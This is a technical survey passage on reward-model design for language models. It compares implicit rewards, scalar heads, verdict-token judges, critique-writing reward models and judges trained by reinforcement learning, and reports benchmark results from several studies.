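Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, provide the most direct test of the head. The "poor" reward in their title is not the verdict token. It is the implicit reward, which scores an answer by how much more probable training has made the answer itself:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

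Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives DPO, so every model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model. This implicit reward uses the language-modeling head at every token of the answer and doesn't require a verdict. Razin and colleagues also trained what they call explicit generative reward models, which are verdict-only judges that score an answer by the probability of Yes. Their main text compares the implicit reward with scalar heads, and their appendices report the results for the Yes token.

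Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to write them. Some researchers had suggested that these models do badly because they must learn both. An implicit reward model can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If that factor is 100 and the model starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer, it can learn to judge answers perfectly and still have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of writing a correct one.

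One test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. An implicit reward model built on the small Pythia-1B model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a scalar-head model, though it never wrote a valid route itself.

Their own explanation concerns what a single training step does to answers outside the training data. To keep the mathematics manageable, they hold the hidden states fixed, so that only the head learns. For a scalar-head model, one step on a chosen and a rejected answer changes the reward of a new answer by

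$$\Delta r_{\text{new}}=\eta\,g\;h_{\text{new}}\cdot(h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that shrinks as the model gets the training pair right. The new answer gains reward if its hidden state resembles that of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one. Its exact words affect its reward only through the hidden state, which tends to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of a good answer should gain reward as well.

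The corresponding formula for the Yes token is longer, but when Yes and No carry all the probability it reduces to

$$\Delta r_{\text{new}}\approx 2\eta\,p(1-p)\,\big[(1-p_{\text{chosen}})\,h_{\text{new}}\cdot h_{\text{chosen}}-p_{\text{rejected}}\,h_{\text{new}}\cdot h_{\text{rejected}}\big]$$

where each p is the probability of Yes before the step, and the one without a subscript belongs to the new answer. The structure is the same. The factor of 2 appears because training moves the Yes vector and the No vector in opposite directions. The chosen and rejected answers now have separate weights instead of the shared g, which is a consequence of the loss and would also happen to a scalar head trained on the same loss.

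The change in the implicit reward, by contrast, is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in the training answers, and the sign of each term depends on whether the two tokens match. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, training that makes "sure" more likely at some point in an answer takes probability away from alternatives such as "absolutely". A paraphrase of the chosen answer can therefore lose reward.

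Razin and colleagues tested this with statements that a model can agree or disagree with. They wrote four chosen replies that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected replies that disagree. They trained on 80 statements, then tested on the same 80 and 40 new ones, using reworded replies such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

Across four small language models, implicit reward models averaged 100% accuracy on the original replies but about 2% on the paraphrases. Guessing would give 50%, so they had learned to rank the paraphrases backward. Scalar-head models and Yes-token judges both ranked every paraphrase correctly. This confirms that a Yes-token judge behaves like a scalar-head model and unlike an implicit reward model. It can't show whether the Yes-token judge or the scalar-head model is better, because both scored perfectly on a test where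 every pair contrasts a yes with a no.

### The Yes token against the scalar head

The realistic experiments are more useful for that. Razin and colleagues trained all three kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds each. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and the other on 1,000 from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the language models and seeds.

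| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Yes token | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held-out | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| | Same, paraphrased | 68.7 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| | Same, in French | 64.5 | 66.0 | 61.6 |
| | Same, in Spanish | 66.2 | 67.2 | 61.2 |
| | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 78.6 | 83.0 |
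| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held-out | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| | UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| | Same, paraphrased | 46.7 | 53.0 | 43.3 |
| | Same, in French | 48.4 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
| | Same, in Spanish | 48.5 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 64.5 | 74.0 |

The Yes token beats the scalar head in nine of the fourteen rows, but that count overstates its advantage. Four of the nine wins come from models trained only on mathematics that then judged versions of the same 200 UltraFeedback examples. The scalar head was at or slightly below chance on those, and the Yes token was a few points above it. The scalar head won by 7 points on RewardBench's mathematics items after training on RewardMATH. Each test set has only 200 examples, so one model's accuracy on it has a sampling error of up to about 3.5 points, and repeating the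 training with new seeds doesn't reduce that error.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the head either, because the scalar-head models were trained on the Bradley-Terry loss and the Yes-token judges on next-token prediction. The difference in loss could explain why the Yes token trailed by almost 4 points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where a rejected answer is often decent and the label No is misleading. On held-out RewardMATH pairs, where the rejected solutions are actually wrong, the Yes token was slightly ahead. Training a scalar head on the classification loss would test this explanation. The comparison does avoid at least one confound from Zhang and colleagues' study, because these Yes-token judges had no extra training in writing solutions.

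The largest gap in the previous section was the lead of more than 20 points that Mahan and colleagues' verdict-only judge had on RewardBench's reasoning items. Razin and colleagues' judges, which read one answer at a time, showed no gap that large. Scoring with the Yes token led by about 4 points on RewardBench code after mathematical training, and both kinds of model were close to chance on RewardBench mathematics after training on UltraFeedback. The training data differ, so these results don't establish what caused Mahan and colleagues' gap, but they make the verdict token a less likely cause.

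Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a model scores two answers. Razin and colleagues measured the average gap for each model, relative to the overall spread of its scores. After training on RewardMATH, this gap on unfamiliar kinds of data was 0.76 for scalar heads and 0.25 for the Yes token. Small gaps can slow reinforcement learning, which needs rewards that distinguish one answer from another. The Yes token's gap is probably smaller because the sigmoid squeezes confident scores together near 0 or 1. If so, using the difference between the logits as the reward would help without changing the ranking.

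### When the judge reads both answers

The later comparisons that favor verdict-only judges are mostly pairwise. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used Llama models of 8 and 3 billion parameters to train a scalar-head model and a judge that answers A or B, both on the same 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up from an overlapping team, repeated the comparison with a million labeled examples from several sources. The examples had no explanations and the baseline judge's loss covers only the label, which implies that this judge also writes nothing first.

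| Study and model size | Test data | Scalar head, one answer at a time | A/B token, both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, 8B | Unified-Feedback, held-out | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| | RewardBench | 74.1 | 80.0 |
| | HHH-Alignment | 76.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM, 3B | Unified-Feedback, held-out | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| | RewardBench | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| | HHH-Alignment | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| GRAM-R², 8B | RM-Bench | 76.0 | 79.2 |
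| | JudgeBench | 74.4 | 76.9 |
| GRAM-R², 3B | RM-Bench | 75.6 | 77.1 |
| | JudgeBench | 73.4 | 76.6 |

HHH-Alignment tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers. The pattern is more consistent than in Razin and colleagues' results. The scalar head scores 2.5 to 3 points higher on familiar data, and the pairwise judge scores 1 to 6 points higher in every test on outside benchmarks. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter judge was ahead in all four categories, so its lead doesn't depend on any single one.

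Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry loss gives such a strong signal that a capable language model overfits to it. Their pairwise judge must handle an instruction and two answers in one sequence, and they argue that this harder task makes it generalize better. If they are right, the judge's advantage comes at least as much from the input format as from next-token scoring. The pairwise judge also uses more computation, because its score averages two readings, one with the answers in each order, to cancel out any preference for the first position.

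A short derivation in *GRAM* shows how little the token itself contributes. Suppose the first answer is the better one, and let d be the logit of A minus the logit of B. When only these two tokens count, next-token training minimizes −log σ(d), which has the form of the Bradley-Terry loss. Wang, Gan and colleagues add label smoothing, a technique that moves a small share ε of the target probability to the wrong label. The loss becomes

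$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(d)+\epsilon\,d$$

Without the second term, a larger d always lowers the loss. With ε at 0.1, as in the paper, the loss is lowest when d is log 9, or about 2.2, which means 90% confidence in the right answer. Smoothing therefore discourages the judge from being overconfident about any single pair.

The pairwise judge resembles Bradley-Terry only in its formula. A scalar-head model scores each answer separately and subtracts one score from the other, whereas the pairwise judge computes both logits from a single hidden state that depends on both answers. The judge can therefore rank answer A above B, B above C, and C above A. A scalar-head model can't produce this cycle because each answer has a fixed score.

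None of these experiments includes a scalar head that reads both answers, which would separate the effect of joint reading from that of the token. *RewardDance* (2025), a study of reward models for image generation, changes the output first and then the input. The image generator FLUX.1-dev scored 70.8 with a reward model that outputs a number for one image at a time, 71.6 with a generative reward model that also reads one image, and 73.0 with one that compares two. A second generator, Seedream, scored 80.7, 81.0 and 81.6. For both generators, comparing two images added about twice as much as switching to generative scoring. The gains are small, and they measure how well a generator does with each reward model, not the reward model's accuracy.

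*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) makes a larger comparison of "discriminative" and "generative" models, across many subjects. Its generative models write out a check before giving a verdict, so their results combine the effect of the head with that of the text. The comparison includes models that judge whole solutions and models that judge each step. For mixed subjects, the paper recommends a generative model that judges whole solutions. When many labels are wrong, it recommends judging whole solutions instead of single steps, without favoring either kind of model.

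### Keeping the language-modeling head without using a verdict

A scalar-head model can also benefit from language modeling without ever producing a verdict token. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) attaches a scalar head but keeps the language-modeling head beside it, with both reading from the same network. In simplified notation, the training loss is

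$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bradley-Terry}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The first term trains the scalar head to rank answers. The second term, weighted by α, trains the language-modeling head on the text of the answers, either by ordinary next-token prediction or by DPO. Training on rankings alone can change the hidden states to track whatever happens to separate chosen from rejected answers in the training data. The text loss penalizes changes that would make the network worse at modeling language, so the network should keep more of what it learned before. After training, only the scalar head is needed.

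Wang, Gan and colleagues retested this idea with the next-token version of the text loss. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the loss raised the scalar-head model's accuracy from 74.1% to 77.4% on RewardBench and from 76.0% to 79.7% on HHH-Alignment. These gains closed more than half of the gap to the pairwise judge on RewardBench and most of it on HHH-Alignment. The loss also raised accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs to 72.7%, the best result of any 8-billion-parameter model they trained.

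With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the same loss made the scalar-head model worse on all three tests, including a drop from 76.1% to 72.4% on HHH-Alignment. Freezing part of the network, a blunter way to preserve its existing knowledge, similarly helped both the scalar-head model and the pairwise judge on RewardBench at 8 billion parameters and hurt both at 3 billion. Perhaps the smaller model's original hidden states were less suited to judging and needed to change more, although two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

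The full GRAM model instead learns to write both answers of each pair from the prompt alone before it sees any preference labels. It then trains on A/B verdicts with label smoothing. At 8 billion parameters, it scored 85.1% on RewardBench, 11 points above the plain scalar-head model. Based on the paper's baselines, moving to a pairwise verdict added 5.9 points, label smoothing added 0.7, and learning to write the answers added the remaining 4.4. At 3 billion parameters, where the text loss had hurt the scalar-head model, learning to write the answers added 4.6 points.

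Training first on unlabeled pairs helps most when labels are scarce. A reward model trained on only 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries reached 56.5% accuracy. Training on 100,000 unlabeled pairs beforehand raised accuracy to 71.6%, and it was still 67.4% when Wang, Gan and colleagues removed everything related to summarization from those pairs. This first stage doesn't require a verdict token, so it could also be used before training a scalar head. Their main comparison doesn't include that combination, so the 4.4-point difference can't be attributed to generative scoring.

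## Does a written critique help a model that keeps its scalar head?

A written critique usually helps. In text-only experiments by two groups, scalar-head models that wrote a critique before scoring beat ordinary scalar-head models by about one to six points on RewardBench, so a critique can raise accuracy without a verdict token. But those models had also trained on critiques. In a 2026 study of image editing, a model that writes nothing when it scores gained nearly six points from critique training alone. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit comes from writing the critique.

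### How Critique-out-Loud is trained

Ankner and colleagues call their critique-then-scalar model Critique-out-Loud, or CLoud. They started from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, the same datasets that Mahan and colleagues used, but had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two new answers to each prompt. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct then picked the better one.

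The larger model also wrote a critique of each answer, reading one answer at a time. It was instructed to describe the answer's good and bad parts and any missing information, without giving a numerical score. Training then took three steps.

1. The base model learns to write the teacher's critiques by next-token prediction.
2. The resulting model writes its own critique of every answer in the training data, and these replace the teacher's critiques.
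3. The researchers add a scalar head and train the whole model on the new data with two losses at once.

In simplified notation, the loss in the third step is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}},\hat c_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}},\hat c_{\text{rejected}})\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, but the head now takes the model's own critique ĉ as input along with the prompt and the answer. The second term, weighted by λ, continues to train the model to write critiques so that it doesn't lose this ability while learning to score.

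The second step matters because the head will later work with critiques by the 8- or 70-billion-parameter model, which makes mistakes that the teacher would not. A head trained only on the teacher's critiques may learn to rely on them too heavily.

### What Critique-out-Loud gained

On RewardBench, CLoud beat the classic scalar-head model by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. It scored higher in all four categories at both sizes. The 8-billion-parameter CLoud model also beat the 70-billion-parameter classic model in Chat and Safety.

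The gains were smaller in best-of-16 selection on ArenaHard, a set of 500 demanding user requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the candidates, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct judged whether the chosen answer was better than one from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Using CLoud instead of the classic model raised the win rate by 1.84 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.89 points at 70 billion. The judge also supplied the training labels and critiques, so a reward model can do well by learning the judge's preferences.

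To test the second training step, Ankner and colleagues also trained versions whose heads learned from the teacher's critiques. The first two rows of the table give their results in percentage points, and the last row gives the sum of the two.

| Comparison | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 70B | ArenaHard, 8B | ArenaHard, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud against the classic model | +4.65 | +5.84 | +1.84 | +0.89 |
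| Effect of using the teacher's critiques instead | −5.60 | −3.03 | −3.31 | −1.56 |
| Teacher-critique version against the classic model | −0.95 | +2.81 | −1.47 | −0.67 |

In three of the four columns, a model whose head was trained on the teacher's critiques did worse than a model with no critiques. The smaller model lost more, as we would expect if its own critiques were further from the teacher's.

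The versions in the last row also trained on the teacher's critiques, and most of them gained nothing, so the critiques may not improve a model just by being in its training data. However, these versions' heads were trained on one kind of critique and then given another, which could have hidden an improvement in the rest of the network.

Averaging the scores from up to 16 critiques added at most 0.70 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.49 at 70 billion, and only in the Reasoning category. Within that category, the 8-billion-parameter model improved steadily only on answers of one or two sentences. On longer answers, its accuracy fell once it averaged more than eight critiques. Averaging didn't help on ArenaHard. CLoud's lead over the classic model therefore doesn't depend on voting, unlike some of the gains in earlier sections.

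### What the classic model did not get

Both kinds of model were trained on the 405-billion-parameter teacher's choice of the better answer in each pair, but only CLoud was also trained on the teacher's critiques. That extra supervision alone might account for some of CLoud's lead.

The choice of base models makes this more likely. The classic model was trained to rank answers right after general text prediction, while CLoud was first trained to read answers and discuss their quality. Even the text loss that Wang, Gan and colleagues retested, which involves no critiques, added 3.3 points on RewardBench for an 8-billion-parameter scalar-head model. The data and starting model were different, so we can't subtract that figure from CLoud's 4.65-point gain, but an effect of that size would account for most of it.

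An example from Ankner and colleagues shows that a model can rank answers correctly even when its critique is wrong. The prompt asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The preferred answer correctly gives −2, while the other makes a sign error and gives −1. The 8-billion-parameter CLoud model wrote similar critiques of both, describing each answer as generally helpful but criticizing it because users might not know the quadratic formula. It also described −1 as the only valid solution, yet it scored the correct answer higher, at 0.0027 compared with −0.0149 for the wrong one.

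The head may have responded to a small difference in tone, since the critique of the wrong answer does include a request to check the solution. It may also have detected the error in the answer itself, as a classic model would have to. A single example can't show which of these is more common.

### Critic-RM and critiques without a teacher

CLoud needs a teacher better than the model it trains, and the developer of the strongest available model doesn't have one. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem with Critic-RM, which starts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and uses that same model to write the training critiques.

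The model writes ten critiques of each answer in the preference data and ends each one with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers discard a pair if the chosen answer's average score is no higher than the rejected answer's. The two versions of Critic-RM then improve the remaining critiques in different ways. In the first, the model summarizes its critiques into new ones. In the second, it grades them and keeps the best two.

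The final training combines a text loss on the critiques with a Bradley-Terry loss on the scores:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}$$

During the first pass through the data, λ is 1, so the model learns only to write critiques. During the second, λ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1. Yu and colleagues chose this schedule because a model benefits from training on many different critiques of the same answer, but a scalar head tends to overfit when trained on the same preference pairs more than once.

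The Critic-RM paper compares its method with a scalar-head model and its own version of CLoud. All three use the same starting model and preference pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent with one critique per answer. CrossEval covers English, reasoning, coding and tool use, QA Feedback covers open-ended questions, and SHP contains Reddit posts.

| Model | RewardBench, overall | RewardBench, Safety | CrossEval | QA Feedback | SHP |
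|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, no critique | 86.4 | 83.8 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
| CLoud, retrained | 87.6 | 89.0 | 72.0 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Critic-RM, summarized critiques | 89.6 | 94.5 | 73.0 | 60.4 | 67.9 |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 90.5 | 94.1 | 74.7 | 60.2 | 66.2 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 3.7% to 7.3%, a range that combines comparisons with two different baselines. Critic-RM scored 3.2 or 4.1 percentage points higher than the scalar-head model on RewardBench, a relative gain of 3.7% or 4.7%. The 7.3% comes from a comparison with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct as an untrained judge. That judge also writes critiques, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

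CLoud's lead over a scalar-head model was only 1.2 points here, compared with 5.84 points in the original 70-billion-parameter experiment. This may be because Yu and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions, which left less for critique training to improve. The preference data also differed. In the same comparison, a scalar-head model that read critiques but did not write them, following *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, scored 87.3%, almost the same as CLoud.

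Well over half of Critic-RM's gain on RewardBench came from the Safety category, where it improved by more than ten points. Mahan and colleagues' reasoning judge also made its largest gain there. Critic-RM's instructions for writing critiques may be partly responsible for its gain, because they differ by type of task. Under the instructions for safety items, the better answer should neither help with a harmful request nor refuse a harmless one. The scalar-head model writes no critiques, so it presumably never received this guidance, and adding it to that model's input might have closed some of the gap.

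Critic-RM also led by 1.1 to 4.6 points on the other three datasets, where safety can't explain the results. Its lead was largest on CrossEval, particularly on items that combine two abilities.

Critic-RM also depended less on formatting. When Yu and colleagues removed the difference in format between chosen and rejected answers in RewardBench's mathematics items, the scalar-head model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while both versions of Critic-RM lost less than one point. Writing a critique before scoring may make a model less sensitive to a solution's format, though training on critiques could have the same effect even if the model writes none at test time.

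In the paper's ablations, keeping λ constant or training on scores before critiques lowered accuracy. Skipping the step that discards pairs also lowered it, especially on the Chat Hard items. That step removes pairs whose labels may be wrong, so it might help even without critiques. If the scalar-head model trained on the full set of pairs, some of Critic-RM's lead could come from cleaner data. Yu and colleagues did not test a model that trains on critiques but scores without writing one, so their ablations don't show how much of the gain comes from training on critiques and how much from writing them before scoring.

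### When the critiques are poor

Results for models that judge answers about images and video are more mixed. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained several kinds of reward model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 200,000 preference pairs, with GPT-4o writing the critiques for the critique-then-scalar model. On the VL-RewardBench benchmark, that model averaged 62.8%, compared with 75.6% for the plain scalar-head model. On Multimodal RewardBench, it nearly matched the scalar-head model, averaging 63.9% to the latter's 64.5%, but only because it led by more than 35 points on safety and bias. It did worse in five of the seven categories, including mathematics, where it trailed by 15 points.

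Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the critiques. Their model follows the method of an earlier paper, *MM-RLHF* (2025), which trains the scalar head on reference critiques instead of the model's own. If they kept that step, the mismatch that hurt CLoud may also explain their result.

The same recipe had worked well in *MM-RLHF* itself, where people wrote the critiques. A scalar-head model ranked 75% of the test pairs correctly. Training it to write a critique before scoring raised this to 79% with the annotators' short notes as training data, and to 85% with notes that GPT-4o had expanded. The test had only 170 pairs, so the first improvement amounts to about seven pairs and could easily be due to chance.

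*MM-RLHF* also directly tests whether a scalar head uses the critique it is given. Replacing the trained model's own critiques of the test answers with human ones raised its accuracy from 85% to 93%. The network was unchanged, so the improvement must have come from the text. This shows that a scalar head can use a good critique. However, the human critiques came from people who had already judged the answers, and a model's own critique contains no such outside information.

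### Training on critiques and scoring without them

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested critique training on its own in *Joint Reward Modeling*. Their reward model judges image edits from the original image, the edited image and the instruction. It has a scalar head and a language-modeling head. During training, the scalar head learns to rank edits and the language-modeling head learns to reproduce critiques written by GPT-5, with 70% of the weight on the critiques. In use, the scalar head scores the edit and the model writes nothing.

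They trained five versions on the same 200,000 samples and changed only the text. The table gives accuracy in percent on two benchmarks.

| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Critiques assigned to the wrong samples | 68.3 | 59.2 |
| Neutral descriptions of the images | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Critiques written without knowing the score | 84.0 | 68.2 |
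| Critiques written to explain a known score | 85.1 | 69.3 |

The best version gained 5.9 points on the first benchmark and 4.1 on the second without generating any text at test time. Most of this gain remained when GPT-5 wrote the critiques without being given each edit's score, so the critiques weren't just repeating the labels. The gain also depended on matching each critique to its images. Training on shuffled critiques made the model much worse than training without text, probably because it learned to predict comments unrelated to the images.

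Neutral descriptions produced about half of the total gain, so much of the benefit may come from learning to notice what changed between two images, and the rest from learning to evaluate the change. A language model such as CLoud may gain less from describing an answer, because the answer is already text.

Yang and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. It rose from 47 without text to 79 with descriptions and 92 with critiques, so training on text changed what the network computes before it scores. But a higher rank is not an improvement in itself. The descriptions produced most of the increase in rank and only about half of the gain in accuracy.

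This experiment makes it plausible that much of the advantage of CLoud and Critic-RM comes from better hidden states, but it doesn't show how much. It used images instead of text, its critiques came from a far stronger model, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether writing a critique before scoring would have raised accuracy further. For CLoud, the missing comparison is with a model that trains on the same critiques but whose scalar head learns to score from the prompt and answer alone. Deleting the critique from a finished CLoud model would not be a fair substitute, because its head was never trained to score an answer without one.

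## Does reasoning still pay when the judge is trained by reinforcement learning?

Written reasoning usually still improves accuracy when the judge is trained by reinforcement learning. Three research groups trained judges with and without it on the same kind of data, and the judges that reasoned did better on every test, by margins from a fraction of a point to more than 20 points. But reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a gain. In a fourth study, judges trained with the most common recipe scored below scalar-head models on every dataset, and a different training loss reversed the result.

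### Learning from the verdict alone

Since 2025, many developers have trained critique-then-verdict judges by trial and error. The judge reads a prompt and two answers and writes several critiques, each ending in a verdict. A critique earns a reward if its verdict matches the label. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each critique's reward with those of the other critiques of the same pair:

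$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of critique i, A_i is its advantage, and G is the number of critiques. Training makes every token of critique i more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if A_i is negative. It also limits the size of each update and penalizes the judge for moving far from its starting version.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses seven critiques per pair and gives each a reward of 1 for a right verdict or −1 for a wrong one. If five verdicts are right, each right critique has an advantage of about 0.63 and each wrong one about −1.58. If all seven verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

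This recipe doesn't require critiques for the judge to imitate. The only outside information is the label, which a scalar-head model also gets, so the recipe can remove the teacher confound that affects models such as CLoud.

The reward depends only on the judge's verdict, not on its critique. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge correctly prefers the more accurate of two lists, partly because the other includes vision loss, which the judge calls untypical. Vision loss is a known complication of the disease, but the critique would still earn the full reward.

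The recipe also takes far more computation. Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning stage generates seven critiques for each of about 64,000 pairs, so one pass requires about 448,000 critiques of up to 8,192 tokens each. A verdict-only judge with ordinary training reads each pair once per pass and predicts one token. Unless both judges are trained by reinforcement learning, a comparison between them therefore mixes the effect of the training method with the effect of written reasoning.

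Most developers still begin with some text from a stronger model to show the judge what a good critique looks like. Chen and colleagues used about 8,700 reasoning traces, which are written explanations that end in a verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first versions. About a quarter reached the wrong verdict, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote those after seeing the right answer.

### Removing the reasoning

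Chen and colleagues compared reasoning judges with judges trained to output only the answer. All the judges started from Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The full training set had about 72,000 pairs covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. The table gives accuracy in percent. RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 everyday scenarios.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
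|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, answers only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Full data, traces first, then answers only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Full data, traces first, then reinforcement learning with reasoning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| 9,000 pairs, answers only | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| 9,000 pairs, traces | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |

On the full data, the reasoning judge leads the answers-only judge by 3.8 points on average. It leads by 7.1 points on RMB and by only half a point on RewardBench.

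The two judges trained on 9,000 pairs both learned by ordinary supervised training, so the training method can't explain their 2.6-point difference. The teachers' traces could explain it, since only one judge saw them. The judge in the table's second row provides a partial check. It studied the same traces, then learned to answer directly, and scored only 0.4 points higher than the judge that never saw them. Either the traces help mainly when the judge goes on reasoning in writing, or the later training on answers erased what the judge had learned from them.

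The table has no judge that learned by reinforcement without writing any reasoning. A short calculation suggests that such a judge would do about as well as one trained in the ordinary way. Suppose the only possible outputs are A and B, and the judge gives the right one with probability p. Each method raises the logit of the right verdict, relative to the wrong one, in proportion to

$$\text{supervised: }\;1-p\qquad\qquad \text{GRPO: }\;\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

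The second expression is the average over many samples, before GRPO's limits and penalties. The two expressions are equal at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1 they are 0.9 and 0.3, and at p = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.3. Both methods push in the same direction and differ only in weighting. GRPO puts less weight on pairs the judge gets badly wrong and more on pairs it already gets right. Trial and error can find little that is new when the judge has only two possible outputs, but a judge that writes hundreds of tokens first has many more ways to reach the right verdict.

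In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of UnifiedReward, an existing judge of images and video. They trained one with GRPO on its answers alone. They taught the other to reason in three stages, training it first on 5,000 reasoning traces from GPT-4o, then on its own traces that had reached the right verdict, and finally with GRPO on the examples it still got wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent, excluding ties for the video benchmark.

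| Judge | VL-RewardBench, overall | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | GenAI-Bench, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward, before further training | 67.5 | 58.1 | 77.2 |
| GRPO on answers alone | 69.0 | 59.1 | 78.4 |
| Full reasoning training | 73.8 | 72.7 | 82.3 |
| Full reasoning training, but answering directly | 73.1 | 70.5 | 81.6 |

Training with GRPO on answers alone added 1.5 points on VL-RewardBench, a small gain in line with the calculation, while full reasoning training added 6.3 points. Most of the difference comes from items about hallucination, where an answer may describe something that isn't in the image. On the items that test reasoning, the two versions differ by only half a point.

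In the last row, the fully trained judge gave its verdict without writing anything and lost only 0.7 points on each of the two overall measures. It kept 4.1 points of its 4.8-point lead over the answers-only version on VL-RewardBench. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on reasoning and didn't require the judge to write any when judging. Yang and colleagues' image-editing model, which learned from critiques and scored without them, is consistent with this.

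The reasoning judge also went through two extra training stages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 66.9% after training on GPT-4o traces, 72.1% after training on its own correct traces and 73.8% after GRPO. GRPO added 1.7 points with reasoning and 1.5 without. The largest single gain, 5.2 points, came from supervised training on the judge's own correct traces, the method that failed for Mahan and colleagues on UltraFeedback.

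In *WavReward*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025) come closest to changing only the reasoning. Their judge, based on the 7-billion-parameter audio model Qwen2.5-Omni, takes a spoken exchange between a user and an assistant as input and scores the reply from 1 to 5. They trained it on about 25,000 exchanges. A reply gets a 1 if its content is wrong, a 3 if the content is right but the voice is unsuitable (cheerful when the user asked for a sad tone, for example), and a 5 if both are right. Human experts checked the scores.

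Ji and colleagues trained both versions on the same data with the same kind of reinforcement learning, and neither used reasoning traces written by a teacher. The version without reasoning had a different prompt and no reward for using the reasoning format, but all other settings were the same. Reasoning raised accuracy from 84.2% to 90.8% on content and from 85.4% to 97.5% on emotion. On exchanges where the assistant had to infer the right tone, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 74.3%.

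The largest gain was on out-of-distribution data, a set of 120 recorded conversations between people and two real voice assistants. Accuracy there rose from 59.1% to 80.8%, or from about 71 correct scores to 97, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance even with so few recordings.

Reinforcement learning without reasoning also did much better in-distribution than ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Omni fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, scored 63.8% on content and 49.1% on emotion. The gap doesn't contradict the calculation above, because that calculation assumes two possible verdicts and an all-or-nothing reward. Ji and colleagues' judge chooses among five scores, and its reward gives partial credit for a near miss, which next-token training doesn't. On the real conversations, though, the judge trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning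 was only 2.4 points ahead of the LoRA version.

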